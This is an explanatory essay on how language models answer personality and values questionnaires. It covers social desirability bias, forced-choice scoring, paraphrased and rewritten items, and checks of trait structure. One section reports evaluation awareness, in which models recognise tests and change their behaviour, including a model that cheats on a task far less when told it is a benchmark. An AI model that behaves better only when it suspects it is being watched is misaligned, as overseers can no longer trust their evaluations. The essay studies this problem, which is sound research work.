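Recall tests cannot detect whether a model recognises a personality test, because a model may recognise one without being able to recite any questionnaire items. It can infer from a newly written statement such as "I remember my colleagues' birthdays" and a scale from 1 to 5 that somebody is assessing its warmth, and which answer would make a good impression.

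To find out whether recognition changes the answers, researchers have to keep the items the same and vary how easy the test is to recognise.

### One item at a time, or twenty

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, tested this by varying how many items a model saw at once. They split a 100-item Big Five questionnaire into batches of one to 20 items and started a new conversation for each batch. Twenty items together look much more like a personality test than a single item, which could come from almost anywhere.

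They also asked the models where the questions came from. Given five randomly chosen items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time. PaLM 2 did so 55 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 45 per cent.

As the batches grew, GPT-4's scores rose on the four traits that people generally approve of and fell on neuroticism, which they don't:

| Trait | One item per batch | 20 items per batch | Size of shift in human standard deviations |
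|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

The last column gives each shift in standard deviations of human scores. The average is 1.20, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 88th percentile.

All eight models that Salecha and colleagues tested shifted in the same direction, but by very different amounts. When the number of items increased from one to ten, GPT-4 shifted by 1.06 human standard deviations, Llama 3 by 0.98, Claude 3 Opus by 0.62, GPT-3.5 by 0.48 and Llama 2 by 0.18. The researchers suggest that models which recognise the survey more often also show more bias, but the two are only loosely related. Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 0.29, less than GPT-3.5, although the Claude 3 family was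 far better at identifying the survey.

### Does recognition cause the shift?

Asking more questions in one batch helps the model recognise the test and lets it keep each answer consistent with the ones before it, as GPT-3 may have done when it rated its values.

Salecha and colleagues avoided this problem by giving GPT-4 one item at a time but telling it that it was completing a Big Five personality survey. Its scores shifted about as much as they did with five items at once. GPT-4 had no other items or answers to be consistent with, so telling it about the survey was enough to change its answers. This is the best evidence in the study that recognising a test affects how the model answers.

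However, the label reveals both that this is a test and what it measures. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, separated the two in OpenAI's safety tests for agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own). Telling an agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed the rate a lot, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved it in opposite directions. These tests were not questionnaires, but if the same holds there, removing the word "test" from a prompt will have little effect when the items still make the trait obvious.

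It is also unclear which of GPT-4's scores is more accurate. The single-item scores are mostly close to 3, the midpoint of the scale. GPT-4 may have often chosen the midpoint because a statement about parties, presented on its own, hardly seems to apply to a language model. If so, the single-item scores are more neutral but no more accurate than the others.

The cause of the shift also can't be inferred from its direction. Salecha and colleagues call it social desirability bias, but a self-description learned in post-training would also produce higher agreeableness and lower neuroticism.

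### Paraphrased, reordered and reversed items

Salecha and colleagues paraphrased the questionnaire by hand to check whether the models were relying on memorised items, and found similar levels of bias. This counts against verbatim recall as the cause of the bias.

But the paraphrases kept the items' meaning, so a model could still tell what they measured and use anything it had learned from training text about how people fill in such forms. Salecha and colleagues suspect that the bias may not appear with questionnaires that are rarer in training text, or with traits that people judge less strongly. Testing a little-known questionnaire on an equally admired trait would help to separate those two possibilities.

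The bias changed little whether the researchers shuffled the whole questionnaire, shuffled the items within each trait or kept the published order. It also persisted at temperatures from 0 to 1.2.

Reverse-keying the items reduced GPT-4's average shift but did not change its direction. The shift was 0.81 points with the standard questionnaire, 0.76 when every item was positively keyed and 0.38 when every item was reverse-keyed through negation. If acquiescence had produced the whole shift, reverse-keying should have reversed its direction.

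Acquiescence does not fully explain the smaller shift for reversed items either. If it did, the result for the standard questionnaire, which mixes both kinds of item, should lie between those for the all-positive and all-reversed versions, but it was no lower than for the all-positive version. Something else about negated sentences probably matters. They may be harder for models to interpret, or, as Salecha and colleagues suggest, models may represent their meaning differently.

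### Whole questionnaires in newer models

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini mostly clinical questionnaires and compared the same two formats, one item per prompt and all items in one prompt. The models were playing a therapy client, so the scores reflect that role at least as much as the models themselves.

When given a whole questionnaire, ChatGPT and Grok often named it and then gave what the researchers call "optimal" answers, which indicated few or no symptoms. Gemini did not do this. The table shows the scores for one version of each model, first with single items and then with the whole questionnaire. Higher scores mean more symptoms.

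| What the questionnaire measures | Maximum | ChatGPT (standard thinking) | Grok 4 Expert | Gemini 3.0 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General anxiety | 21 | 7 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 7 → 16 |
| Health anxiety | 54 | 15 → 0 | 13 → 0 | 8 → 38 |
| Social anxiety | 68 | 21 → 0 | 8 → 0 | 21 → 18 |
| Depression | 30 | 13 → 0 | 10 → 0 | 12 → 11 |
| Obsessive-compulsive symptoms | 72 | 12 → 0 | 19 → 0 | 28 → 36 |

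On general anxiety, all three models scored 7 when given the items one at a time. When given the whole questionnaire at once, two scored zero and Gemini scored 16, which is severe by the cut-off for people. A researcher who used only one format could therefore conclude that the models were alike or that they were very different, depending on which they chose.

Other results fit this pattern less well. The faster version of ChatGPT, called Instant, went from 3 to 30 out of 42 on an autism screening questionnaire when it saw all the items together, which is not what we would expect from a model hiding symptoms. On the Big Five, seeing the whole questionnaire raised neuroticism from 3.4 to 3.8 in ChatGPT and from 2.6 to 3.8 in Grok, even though both models now reported no anxiety. One possible reason is that the neuroticism scale was scored backwards.

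Claude refused to play the client and would not answer the questionnaires as a description of its own inner life. Khadangi and colleagues treat this as a negative control because it shows that not every model produces such profiles. But Claude's scores are missing rather than low, and its refusal doesn't show how it would answer a questionnaire that it recognised and agreed to complete.

Khadangi and colleagues later tested recognition more directly by giving the seven-item anxiety questionnaire one item at a time in 100 sessions with versions of ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, then asking the models whether they recognised it. The models named it correctly every time, so presenting the items singly in one conversation had not hidden the test. Yet the average score was 13.1 with a warm interviewer and 0.04 with a neutral one, so recognition alone does not determine the answers. The role the model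 is playing may determine whether recognising the test leads to healthy-looking answers or to those of a convincing patient.

### Choosing between equally attractive statements

If researchers can't stop a model from recognising a test, they can make it harder for the model to use that recognition to look good. On an ordinary rating scale, a model can look good by agreeing with every admirable statement. On a forced-choice questionnaire, it must choose which of two statements describes it more accurately. If both are equally admirable, neither choice makes it look better.

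Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built such a questionnaire from 98 items in the International Personality Item Pool. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rate the desirability of every item 30 times on a scale from 1 to 9, then averaged the ratings. As a check, they also had both models rate 100 trait adjectives, and these ratings correlated at 0.95 with ratings from people.

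A program then searched for the 30 pairs with the smallest differences in desirability. The two statements in a pair had to measure different traits, each trait had to appear 12 times, and each combination of two traits had to appear three times. The largest difference within a pair was 0.18 points and the average was 0.03. These are some of the pairs:

| Statement | Desirability | Paired with | Desirability |
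|---|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party. | 6.47 | Enjoy wild flights of fantasy. | 6.45 |
| Respect others. | 9.00 | Remain calm under pressure. | 9.00 |
| Cut others to pieces. | 1.00 | Dislike myself. | 1.02 |

The model answers on a seven-point scale from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate". Simply counting its choices would not give usable scores, because every point for one trait is a point lost for another, and all respondents would end up with the same total. Okada and colleagues instead used a statistical model that works backwards from the choices to the traits. It assigns each statement *j* a strength

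μ*ⱼ* = *aⱼ*θ

where θ is the respondent's level of the trait and *aⱼ* is how strongly the statement reflects it, with a minus sign for reverse-keyed items. The answer depends on the difference between the right and left statements:

η = (μ_right − μ_left) / √2

The probability of an answer of *k* or higher is 1 / (1 + exp(−(η − κ))), where κ is a threshold that the model estimates for each answer and each pair. Suppose a respondent scores 1 on extraversion and −0.5 on openness, and *a* is 1 for both statements in the first pair. Then η is −1.5 / √2, or −1.06. If the threshold for preferring the right-hand statement is zero, the respondent will choose "wild flights of fantasy" about 26 per cent of the time.

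### How much the bias falls

Okada and colleagues tested the questionnaire on nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. The rating-scale version used the same 60 statements as the pairs. They wrote 50 personas with known Big Five profiles, describing each trait with adjectives and words such as "extremely" or "a bit". Each model played every persona twice in each format, once told to answer honestly and once told to make the best possible impression.

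For each trait, the researchers subtracted the honest score from the faked one, then divided the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences across personas. They flipped the sign for neuroticism so that a positive result always meant a move towards the more desirable end. This measure can be very large if all personas shift by a similar amount, so it can't be compared with the 1.20 human standard deviations that Salecha and colleagues found.

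Nine models and five traits gave 45 comparisons in each format. The instruction to look good produced a significant shift in all 45 comparisons on the rating scale but in only four with the matched pairs.

A format that measured nothing could also produce this result, so Okada and colleagues checked how well the honest scores matched the profiles they had written. The match was usually closer with the rating scale, but with the matched pairs most models' correlations were still at least 0.5, which the researchers consider acceptable. The comparison slightly disadvantages the pairs, because the model gives 30 answers instead of 60. Having fewer answers per profile also makes a real shift harder to detect, which could account for some of the drop from 45 to four.

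The scoring equations show a more basic limitation. Suppose a respondent becomes more agreeable, conscientious, extraverted and open, and less neurotic, all by the same amount. If *a* is the same size for every statement, both statements in each of the 30 pairs gain or lose equally, so η doesn't change and the questionnaire cannot detect the improvement, whether it is faked or real. In practice *a* varies between statements, so some information about the overall level remains. But the format is much better at showing which traits stand out within a profile than how admirable the whole profile is.

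The study also leaves open how models answer without a persona. Okada and colleagues could check the personas' answers against the profiles they had written, but there is no known profile for GPT-5 without a persona. They also measured how far models can fake their answers when told to, which may differ from how much the answers shift when models merely recognise a test.

### How often current models suspect a test

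Many models now recognise when they are being tested. According to Hsu and Arnesen, these models often write that they are being tested and guess at what the test measures, and they occasionally change their behaviour as a result.

Anthropic has tried to measure how often awareness of being tested affects what its Claude Mythos 5.2 model does, in an audit discussed by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, the audit linked this awareness to a specific choice by the model in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

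A small experiment suggests that the effect of recognising a test can differ sharply between successive models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53. peralice calls the work, which covers one task, very tentative. Even so, it suggests that a questionnaire result from 2024 may not describe how a current model reacts to being tested.

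### Choosing the batch size, disguise and answer format

Because the number of items shown at once can change the result so much, it makes sense to give the questionnaire once with each item in a new conversation and once with all items together. The whole form is closer to what people saw when psychologists collected the published norms. Single items prevent the model from matching its answers to each other. If the two scores differ, both belong in the report, since neither is automatically the true one. A third run, with single items and the questionnaire's name in the prompt, can show how much of the difference comes from the model recognising the test.

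Researchers also need to check whether disguising the questions worked. They can show the disguised questions to the same model and ask what they measure, using a separate conversation so that this doesn't influence its answers to the questionnaire. If the model names the trait, the disguise has failed. If it doesn't, the disguise may have worked, or the model may have recognised more than it reported. Raising the topics in ordinary conversation hides the test better than splitting up the items, but the answers can't then be scored with a published key or compared with human norms.

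Matched pairs suit a researcher who wants to know whether a model is more agreeable than conscientious, especially if the model is likely to recognise the test. They are a poor way to find out whether it is agreeable in absolute terms, as a score of 4.5 out of 5 seems to show. That still requires a rating scale, and it helps to give the scale twice, once with an instruction to answer honestly and once with an instruction to make the best possible impression. If the model scores 4.5 both times, its score under the honesty instruction may already reflect the best impression it can make, and only its behaviour can show whether the description is accurate.

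## Rewriting the items to remove familiar wording and obvious cues

Splitting up a questionnaire or pairing its statements leaves the published wording unchanged. A model's score may depend on that wording, either because the model has memorised it or because it reveals which trait is being measured. Rewording the items is the most direct way to check, and each kind of rewording tests a different explanation.

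| Change | Example | Explanation it tests | What a stable score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New order of items | The item about talking comes last, not first | Influence of earlier answers | Recall and recognition |
| New order or labels for the answers | "Agree strongly" moves from the top of the list to the bottom | Preference for a position or a letter | Recall and recognition |
| Paraphrase | "Is talkative" becomes "talks a lot" | Recall of exact wording | Recognition of the construct |
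| Translation | The item appears in Russian | Recall of the English wording | Recognition, and recall of a published translation |
| Scenario | The model advises someone who likes to walk alone | Recall, and habits tied to rating scales | Recognition, if the options reveal the trait |
| Fewer construct cues | "Is talkative" becomes "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say" | Recognition of the construct | Recognition from whatever cues remain |

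As with the paraphrases by Salecha and colleagues, a score that stays the same after rewording is evidence against verbatim recall, but the model may still recognise which trait an item measures. "Is talkative" and "talks a lot" are both plainly about extraversion, so a model that answers like a sociable person will give both the same rating.

A score that changes after a paraphrase is hard to interpret too. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends comparing a model's answers to equivalent versions of a test, and treats systematic differences as a sign that the model is retrieving training text. However, models' answers also change when researchers alter things unrelated to memory of an item.

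### The order and labels of the answers

In the best-known early demonstration, *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, about topics such as sex, income and health insurance. They recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer letter ("A", "B" and so on), then repeated each question with the answers in many different orders.

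They defined A-bias as the difference between how often a model picks "A" across all these orders and 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of options. A model that ignores the letters scores 0, and one that always picks "A" on a two-option question scores 0.5. Every model showed substantial A-bias, and the small ones showed the most. With GPT-2, the standard order of the two answers to the question about sex made men over-represented in the simulated population, while reversing them could make women heavily over-represented.

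When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over the answer orders, the base models' answers were close to uniform, as if the models had picked at random. Answers from instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question. The result does not mean that a current assistant rates "is helpful and unselfish with others" at random, because the models date from 2024 or earlier and a census question has no approved answer that an assistant might have learned.

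The usual remedy is to give every item with its answer options in both orders and average the results. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) review earlier experiments and report that telling the model the order is random does not remove the bias. But averaging can hide the bias. A model that always picks the first option on a five-point scale scores 5 in one order and 1 in the other, which averages to a neutral 3. Reporting the score for each order alongside the average makes this visible.

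### 250 orders and 100 paraphrases

Some early researchers thought the scores were robust. *Who is ChatGPT?* (2023) cites tests in which OpenAI's models gave reliable scores even when the items were rephrased, shuffled or translated. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) varies five features of the prompt, including the wording of the items, because models may have learned habitual responses to the published wording. It plots 2,500 results, all from GPT-3.5.

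Later work with more models is less reassuring. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues tested 25 open models with the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, which together have 71 items. Their framework, PERSIST, includes 250 random question orders and 100 paraphrases of each question. Another model wrote the paraphrases, and two of the researchers checked them. The main experiments used a temperature of zero, so differences between runs came from the prompts.

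For each item, Tosato and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of a model's answers across runs. Larger models' answers varied less, but even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. They conclude that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour.

This figure is weak support for that conclusion. A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. A Big Five trait score averages about nine items, so if the items varied independently, its standard deviation would be only about 0.1. It would be larger if some item orders shifted all the answers in the same direction. Order matters only when the model can see its earlier answers, so giving each item in a new conversation removes this source of variation.

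Paraphrasing made answers more variable than reordering alone in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but not in the 19 smaller ones. Larger models may have memorised more about the familiar wording, so changing it would disrupt their answers more. They may also be better at detecting small differences in meaning. The comparison measures how much answers vary, so it cannot show whether the published wording shifts scores in a particular direction, as recalled answers would.

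In most of the models tested, answers varied more when the model reasoned step by step before answering, as many current models do. Adapting the items to language models, for example by replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", did little to reduce the variation. Researchers have also written questionnaires specifically for models, as in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026).

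### Translated items

Translation is a poor test of memorisation, even though it changes every word of an item. In *AIPsychoBench*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) translated 21 questionnaires with 112 subscales from English into seven languages and gave them to six models. In 43 of the subscales, the average difference from the English score was between 5 and 20.2 per cent of the highest possible score, or about a quarter of a point to one point on a five-point scale.

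The largest deviation was in Arabic, on a subscale about God's love as a source of self-worth. The model's failure to recall the English wording is unlikely to explain why that score rose. The model may have answered more as Arabic writers would, or the translated items may have had a slightly different meaning.

Translation seems to affect comparisons between models less than it affects the scores themselves. Didenko and colleagues wrote two-option scenarios about cultural values and gave them to 20 models, 11 of which also answered in Russian. Changes in role, topic, language and temperature moved some scores by more than 20 per cent of the scale, but the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same. So a claim that one model is more traditional than another may be sound even when neither model's score means much on its own.

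### Turning statements into scenarios

A scenario item describes a situation and asks what to do, so the model doesn't have to describe itself. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) built 8,000 of these for a test called TRAIT. They started from the same 71 items as PERSIST and had GPT-4 expand them into 1,600 more specific descriptions, such as a preference for sociable hobbies over solitary ones. They then matched each description with five everyday situations from a large database, and GPT-4 wrote a question and four possible answers for each situation.

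In one scenario, a person walks to clear their mind and finds that inviting friends makes the walks less peaceful. Two answers suggest company, which counts towards extraversion, and two suggest solitude. The model's score depends on the probability it assigns to each answer, averaged over two arrangements of the options.

Lee and colleagues report that TRAIT is more reliable than the questionnaires it came from. The table shows averages for eight models, most of them small by current standards. The first two rows show the percentage of refusals, and the other rows show the percentage of answers that changed.

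| | Big Five Inventory | TRAIT, Big Five | Short Dark Triad | TRAIT, dark traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, free answer | 53.9 | 3.1 | 45.7 | 3.3 |
| Refusals, multiple choice | 30.8 | 0.0 | 27.7 | 0.0 |
| Different instructions | 37.2 | 31.6 | 54.7 | 28.1 |
| Options in another order | 62.0 | 33.5 | 66.5 | 28.2 |
| Paraphrased items | 22.9 | 24.5 | 27.3 | 16.8 |

The scenarios almost eliminated refusals and made the order of the options matter much less. But for the Big Five, they did not make answers more stable under paraphrase, which is the most relevant check on familiar wording. Paraphrasing still changed about a quarter of the answers.

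The evidence for TRAIT's validity also does not rule out that models recognise what the items measure. When the researchers told a model to be high or low on a Big Five trait, its TRAIT score moved in the right direction in 77.5 per cent of cases, compared with 45 per cent for the Big Five Inventory. TRAIT can therefore detect an instructed personality. Two psychologists who judged whether answers indicated a high or low level of a trait were right 97.5 per cent of the time on a sample of 200 items. This supports the scoring key, but if the direction of an answer is that clear to a psychologist, it is probably clear to a language model too.

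Lee and colleagues also checked how often a model made the same choice in all five situations written for one description. For conscientiousness, the choices were unanimous for 46.4 per cent of descriptions. For agreeableness, they split three to two for 51.9 per cent, not far from the 62.5 per cent expected from random choices. The paper's claim of a consistent personality therefore fits some traits much better than others, although the researchers point out that people adapt to situations too.

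### Scoring realistic replies

Song and colleagues measured the probabilities that eight open models assigned to particular replies to ordinary requests, without asking the models to choose between options. They then compared these probabilities with the same models' questionnaire scores. They tested a smaller and a larger version of Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS.

The replies came from Value Portrait, a collection of 104 real questions that people had put to chatbots, advice columns and online forums. Each question has five candidate replies. 681 people rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking and filled in short values and personality questionnaires. A reply counted as benevolent, for example, if its similarity ratings had a correlation of at least 0.30 with people's benevolence scores. This produced 286 links between replies and values and 228 between replies and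 Big Five traits.

A language model assigns a probability to every successive piece of a text, and adding up the logarithms gives log *P*(*r* | *s*), the log-probability of reply *r* to question *s*. The score for a construct *c* is

score(*c*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ*ₛ* (1/|*Rₛ*|) Σ*ᵣ* log *P*(*r* | *s*)

where *S* is the set of questions with at least one reply linked to *c*, and *Rₛ* is the set of those replies for question *s*. The calculation averages within each question before averaging across questions, so a question with several benevolent replies doesn't count more than the others. The scores are negative, and a score closer to zero means more probable replies. Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, scored −161.8 on benevolence and −204.9 on hedonism. Only the order of the constructs within a model is meaningful.

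The method has two obvious weaknesses. First, longer replies have lower probabilities simply because they contain more words. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis using the average probability per token (a short piece of text that a model processes at a time), and the gap between the two kinds of profile remained. Second, the model did not write the candidate replies. When the researchers ranked the five candidates together with ten replies that the model had written, the best candidate had a median rank of 4 out of 15. But for four of the eight models its median rank was between 9 and 11, so these models usually assigned higher probabilities to most of their own replies than to any of the candidates.

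### Questionnaire profiles and reply profiles

Song and colleagues compared two profiles of the same model using Spearman's rank correlation, ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)], where *n* is the number of constructs and *d* is the difference between a construct's ranks in the two profiles. The correlation ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite rankings. If two rankings of five traits differ only in the order of two neighbouring traits, it is 0.9.

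| Profiles compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Values questionnaire, 40 and 21 items | 0.74 |
| Big Five Inventory, 44 and 10 items | 0.77 |
| Realistic replies and 40-item values questionnaire | 0.31 |
| Realistic replies and 21-item values questionnaire | 0.28 |
| Realistic replies and 44-item Big Five Inventory | 0.26 |
| Realistic replies and 10-item Big Five Inventory | 0.11 |

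Scores on the questionnaires matched each other far more closely than they matched the replies. Some of that agreement arises because the short questionnaires are abridged versions of the long ones. Models also differed widely. The correlation between the replies and the 44-item inventory was 0.90 for the largest Qwen 3 model and −0.50 for the larger Gemma 3 model, but these figures are very unstable because each comes from ranking only five traits.

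A disposition should also make a model respond similarly to different items for the same construct. Song and colleagues measured this with η², the share of the variation in item scores that the construct explains. If a model scores 5 and 4 on two agreeableness items and 2 and 1 on two neuroticism items, η² is 0.9. If it scores 5 and 1 on agreeableness and 4 and 2 on neuroticism, both constructs average 3 and η² is 0. If items are grouped at random, η² averages (*K* − 1)/(*N* − 1) for *K* constructs and *N* items.

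| | η² | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 40-item values questionnaire | 0.526 | 0.231 |
| 44-item Big Five Inventory | 0.492 | 0.093 |
| Realistic replies, values | 0.038 | 0.040 |
| Realistic replies, Big Five | 0.018 | 0.029 |

The construct being measured explained about half of the variation in the questionnaire answers, but no more of the variation in the realistic replies than would be expected by chance. A model that assigned a high probability to one agreeable reply was therefore not especially likely to do the same for another.

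The models' ability to recognise what an item measures could explain the difference. Song and colleagues showed seven of the models one item and one construct at a time and asked whether the item measured that construct. The average F1 score was 0.69 and 0.72 for the two values questionnaires, 0.83 and 0.80 for the two versions of the Big Five Inventory, and 0.09 for the realistic replies. One of the agreeable replies, for instance, is about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend, and nothing in its wording suggests agreeableness.

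### Answering as a man, a pensioner or a conservative

Giving the models personas widened the gap. Song and colleagues assigned seven of the models eight personas, such as being male, at least 80 years old or politically right-wing, and measured how each persona changed the models' values. They compared these changes with real differences between groups among 37,398 people in the European Social Survey. They used cosine similarity, which is −1 when two sets of changes are exact opposites.

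The average was 0.60 for the 40-item questionnaire, 0.47 for the 21-item one and −0.03 for the realistic replies. The questionnaire results were closest to the human differences for age and politics. Relative to the spread of each profile, their shifts were more than three times as large as the human differences. The realistic replies changed with the persona, but the changes didn't match how people's values differ. The male persona shifted them roughly opposite to how men differ from the population (−0.59), while the female persona shifted them in the right direction (0.62).

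A model can therefore fill in a questionnaire much as an older person would without assigning a higher probability to an older person's replies. General knowledge of what older or left-wing people value would be enough to produce such answers. Recall of published survey results is not an obvious explanation, since the European Social Survey uses a 21-item questionnaire and the models matched people better on the 40-item one.

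### Rewriting 84 items

All these comparisons change the task as well as the cues. To isolate the cues, Song and colleagues rewrote the 40 items of the values questionnaire and the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory, keeping the answer scale, the intended construct and the direction of scoring. They mostly replaced trait words with a specific behaviour, as with "is talkative" in the table at the start of this section. These are some of the others:

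| Construct | Original item | Rewritten item |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness, reverse-keyed | starts quarrels with others | turns small disagreements over dinner into raised voices |
| Conscientiousness, reverse-keyed | tends to be disorganized | hunts for keys, chargers, and paperwork nearly every morning |
| Extraversion | is outgoing, sociable | leaves a party with three new phone numbers |

The rewriting made the constructs harder to recognise but did not hide them. A sentence encoder matched about 77 per cent of the original items in each questionnaire to the right construct, but only 43 per cent of the rewritten values items and 48 per cent of the rewritten Big Five items. The language models' performance fell much less, with F1 dropping from 0.85 to 0.68 on the Big Five Inventory and only from 0.70 to 0.63 on the values questionnaire.

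All eight models then answered the new items. On the Big Five Inventory, average η² fell from 0.492 to 0.241, and it fell in every model (*p* = 0.004). The rewriting removed about 63 per cent of the structure above the level expected by chance. In four models, the remaining structure was indistinguishable from chance, although one of them had shown no clear structure on the original items either.

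The result for values was weaker. Average η² fell from 0.526 to 0.432, a loss of about a third of the structure above chance. It fell in five models and rose in three, and the overall change was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.078). A large fall would have been surprising, since the models could still recognise the values almost as well as before.

Rewriting the items changed the order of the constructs less than it changed the consistency of the items. The rank correlation between the original and rewritten profiles averaged 0.72 for values and 0.65 for the Big Five. A model that placed agreeableness above neuroticism on the familiar items would often still do so on the rewritten ones.

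### Base models and instruction-tuned models

If models learn in post-training to give the approved answer to an obvious question, instruction-tuned models should depend on the cues more than base models. Song and colleagues tested this on four base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Because base models do not reliably answer in the required format, they used the probabilities that both kinds of model assigned to the numbered options. The η² values are therefore not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

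| Average η² | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Values, original items | 0.417 | 0.613 |
| Values, rewritten items | 0.453 | 0.447 |
| Big Five, original items | 0.379 | 0.361 |
| Big Five, rewritten items | 0.192 | 0.163 |

For values, instruction tuning made the answers more consistent on the original items but made almost no difference on the rewritten ones. This pattern appeared in all four pairs, but with only four pairs the *p*-value could not fall below the usual 0.05 threshold (*p* = 0.0625). The pattern did not appear on the Big Five Inventory.

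Instruction tuning also raised questionnaire scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.88 points. The corresponding scores for realistic replies rose in seven comparisons and fell in five. Training changed the replies in similar ways across the four pairs, but those changes did not match the changes in questionnaire scores. One would expect this if models learn how to describe themselves partly separately from how they reply.

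On TRAIT, however, Lee and colleagues found that an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 scored 22.9 points higher on agreeableness, on a scale of 100, than a base version. TRAIT displays the possible answers side by side, which makes the kind answer easy to pick out, whereas Song and colleagues did not show the alternatives to the models they tested. The two studies also tested different models, so the format is only one possible reason for the discrepancy.

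### Do the rewritten items still measure the traits?

Rewriting an item can make it a worse measure of the trait. Someone can be disorganised without ever losing their keys, so even people's answers to items about keys, forgotten attachments and laundry may agree with each other less than their answers to items that use the words "disorganized", "careless" and "lazy". Some of the new items also apply poorly to a language model, which doesn't own keys or go to parties, whereas "tends to be disorganized" could at least describe its work. Either problem would lower η² even if recognition had no effect.

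The study offers some evidence against this objection. If the rewriting had only added noise, the questionnaire profiles should have agreed less with the realistic replies. Instead, the average rank correlation between them rose from 0.31 to 0.42 for values and from 0.26 to 0.46 for the Big Five. On the values questionnaire, the base models' answers were also at least as consistent with the rewritten items as with the originals, so the rewritten items are unlikely to be much worse in themselves. On the Big Five Inventory, however, the base models' η² fell by about half. Either those rewritten items are worse, or base models also rely on trait words.

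The first argument relies on the realistic replies being a good benchmark, but they may not be. With about 46 ratings per reply, unrelated measures show a correlation of 0.30 by chance about once in 47 tests. Testing 520 replies against 15 constructs takes 7,800 tests, so chance alone could have produced around 165 of the 514 links.

Song and colleagues used the human ratings, with data from 559 participants, to identify the links in one group of people and test them on others. People identified more with replies that matched their own questionnaire profile, for both values and traits (*p* = 0.001), but the relationships were weak, with partial correlations of 0.060 and 0.034.

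They also calculated η² from the human ratings. For values it was 0.084, clearly above the 0.023 expected without any structure, while the models scored 0.022 on the same replies. The values measure can therefore detect structure that the models lack. For the Big Five, the human figure of 0.032 was not significantly different from the expected 0.018, so the models' lack of structure there may be due to a flaw in the measure.

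Rewriting had its clearest effect on the Big Five Inventory, but the human check failed there. The check worked on the values questionnaire, where the effect of rewriting was doubtful. Giving the original and rewritten items to a few hundred people would help show whether rewriting damaged the items. If people answered the rewritten items almost as consistently as the originals and the models did not, damaged items would no longer plausibly explain the fall in the models' consistency.

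## Checking whether the answers have the structure of traits

If a personality questionnaire works as intended, people's answers group by trait. Someone who agrees with "I comfort people who are upset" should also tend to agree with "I trust people easily", but neither answer should help much in predicting whether they keep their files in order.

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether language models show this pattern, partly because they counted different things as respondents: separate models, repeated runs of one model, or characters that a model plays.

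### High consistency with the wrong structure

Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, depends on the number of items in a scale, *k*, and their average correlation, *r*. For standardised items it is

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The formula uses only the correlations within a scale, so alpha cannot show whether the items correlate just as strongly with items from other scales. The table shows invented correlations for a questionnaire with two agreeableness items and two conscientiousness items. The values for people are before the slash, and those for language models are after it.

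| | Comforts people | Trusts people | Finishes tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts people | 0.8 / 0.8 | | |
| Finishes tasks | 0.1 / 0.8 | 0.1 / 0.8 | |
| Keeps files in order | 0.1 / 0.8 | 0.1 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.8 |

Alpha is 2 × 0.8 / 1.8, or 0.89, for both scales in both groups. A researcher who reported only alpha would conclude that the questionnaire worked equally well for people and models.

Factor analysis uses all the correlations together to estimate how few underlying dimensions could account for them. Principal component analysis, a simpler related method, finds two components in the human data, which correspond to the two traits and together explain 90 per cent of the variation. In the models' data, a single component explains 85 per cent. The models' agreeableness and conscientiousness scores therefore measure the same thing, which could be a trait, a tendency to give socially desirable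 answers or a tendency to agree with the questionnaire's statements.

Measurement invariance is a stricter requirement. Researchers first check that the same factors fit both the models' and the humans' answers. They then check that each item has the same loading (the strength of its link to the factor) in both groups, and that models and humans with the same level of the trait give the same average answer to each item. If any of these checks fails, comparing a model's agreeableness score of 4.5 with the human average means little.

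### The case for measurable traits

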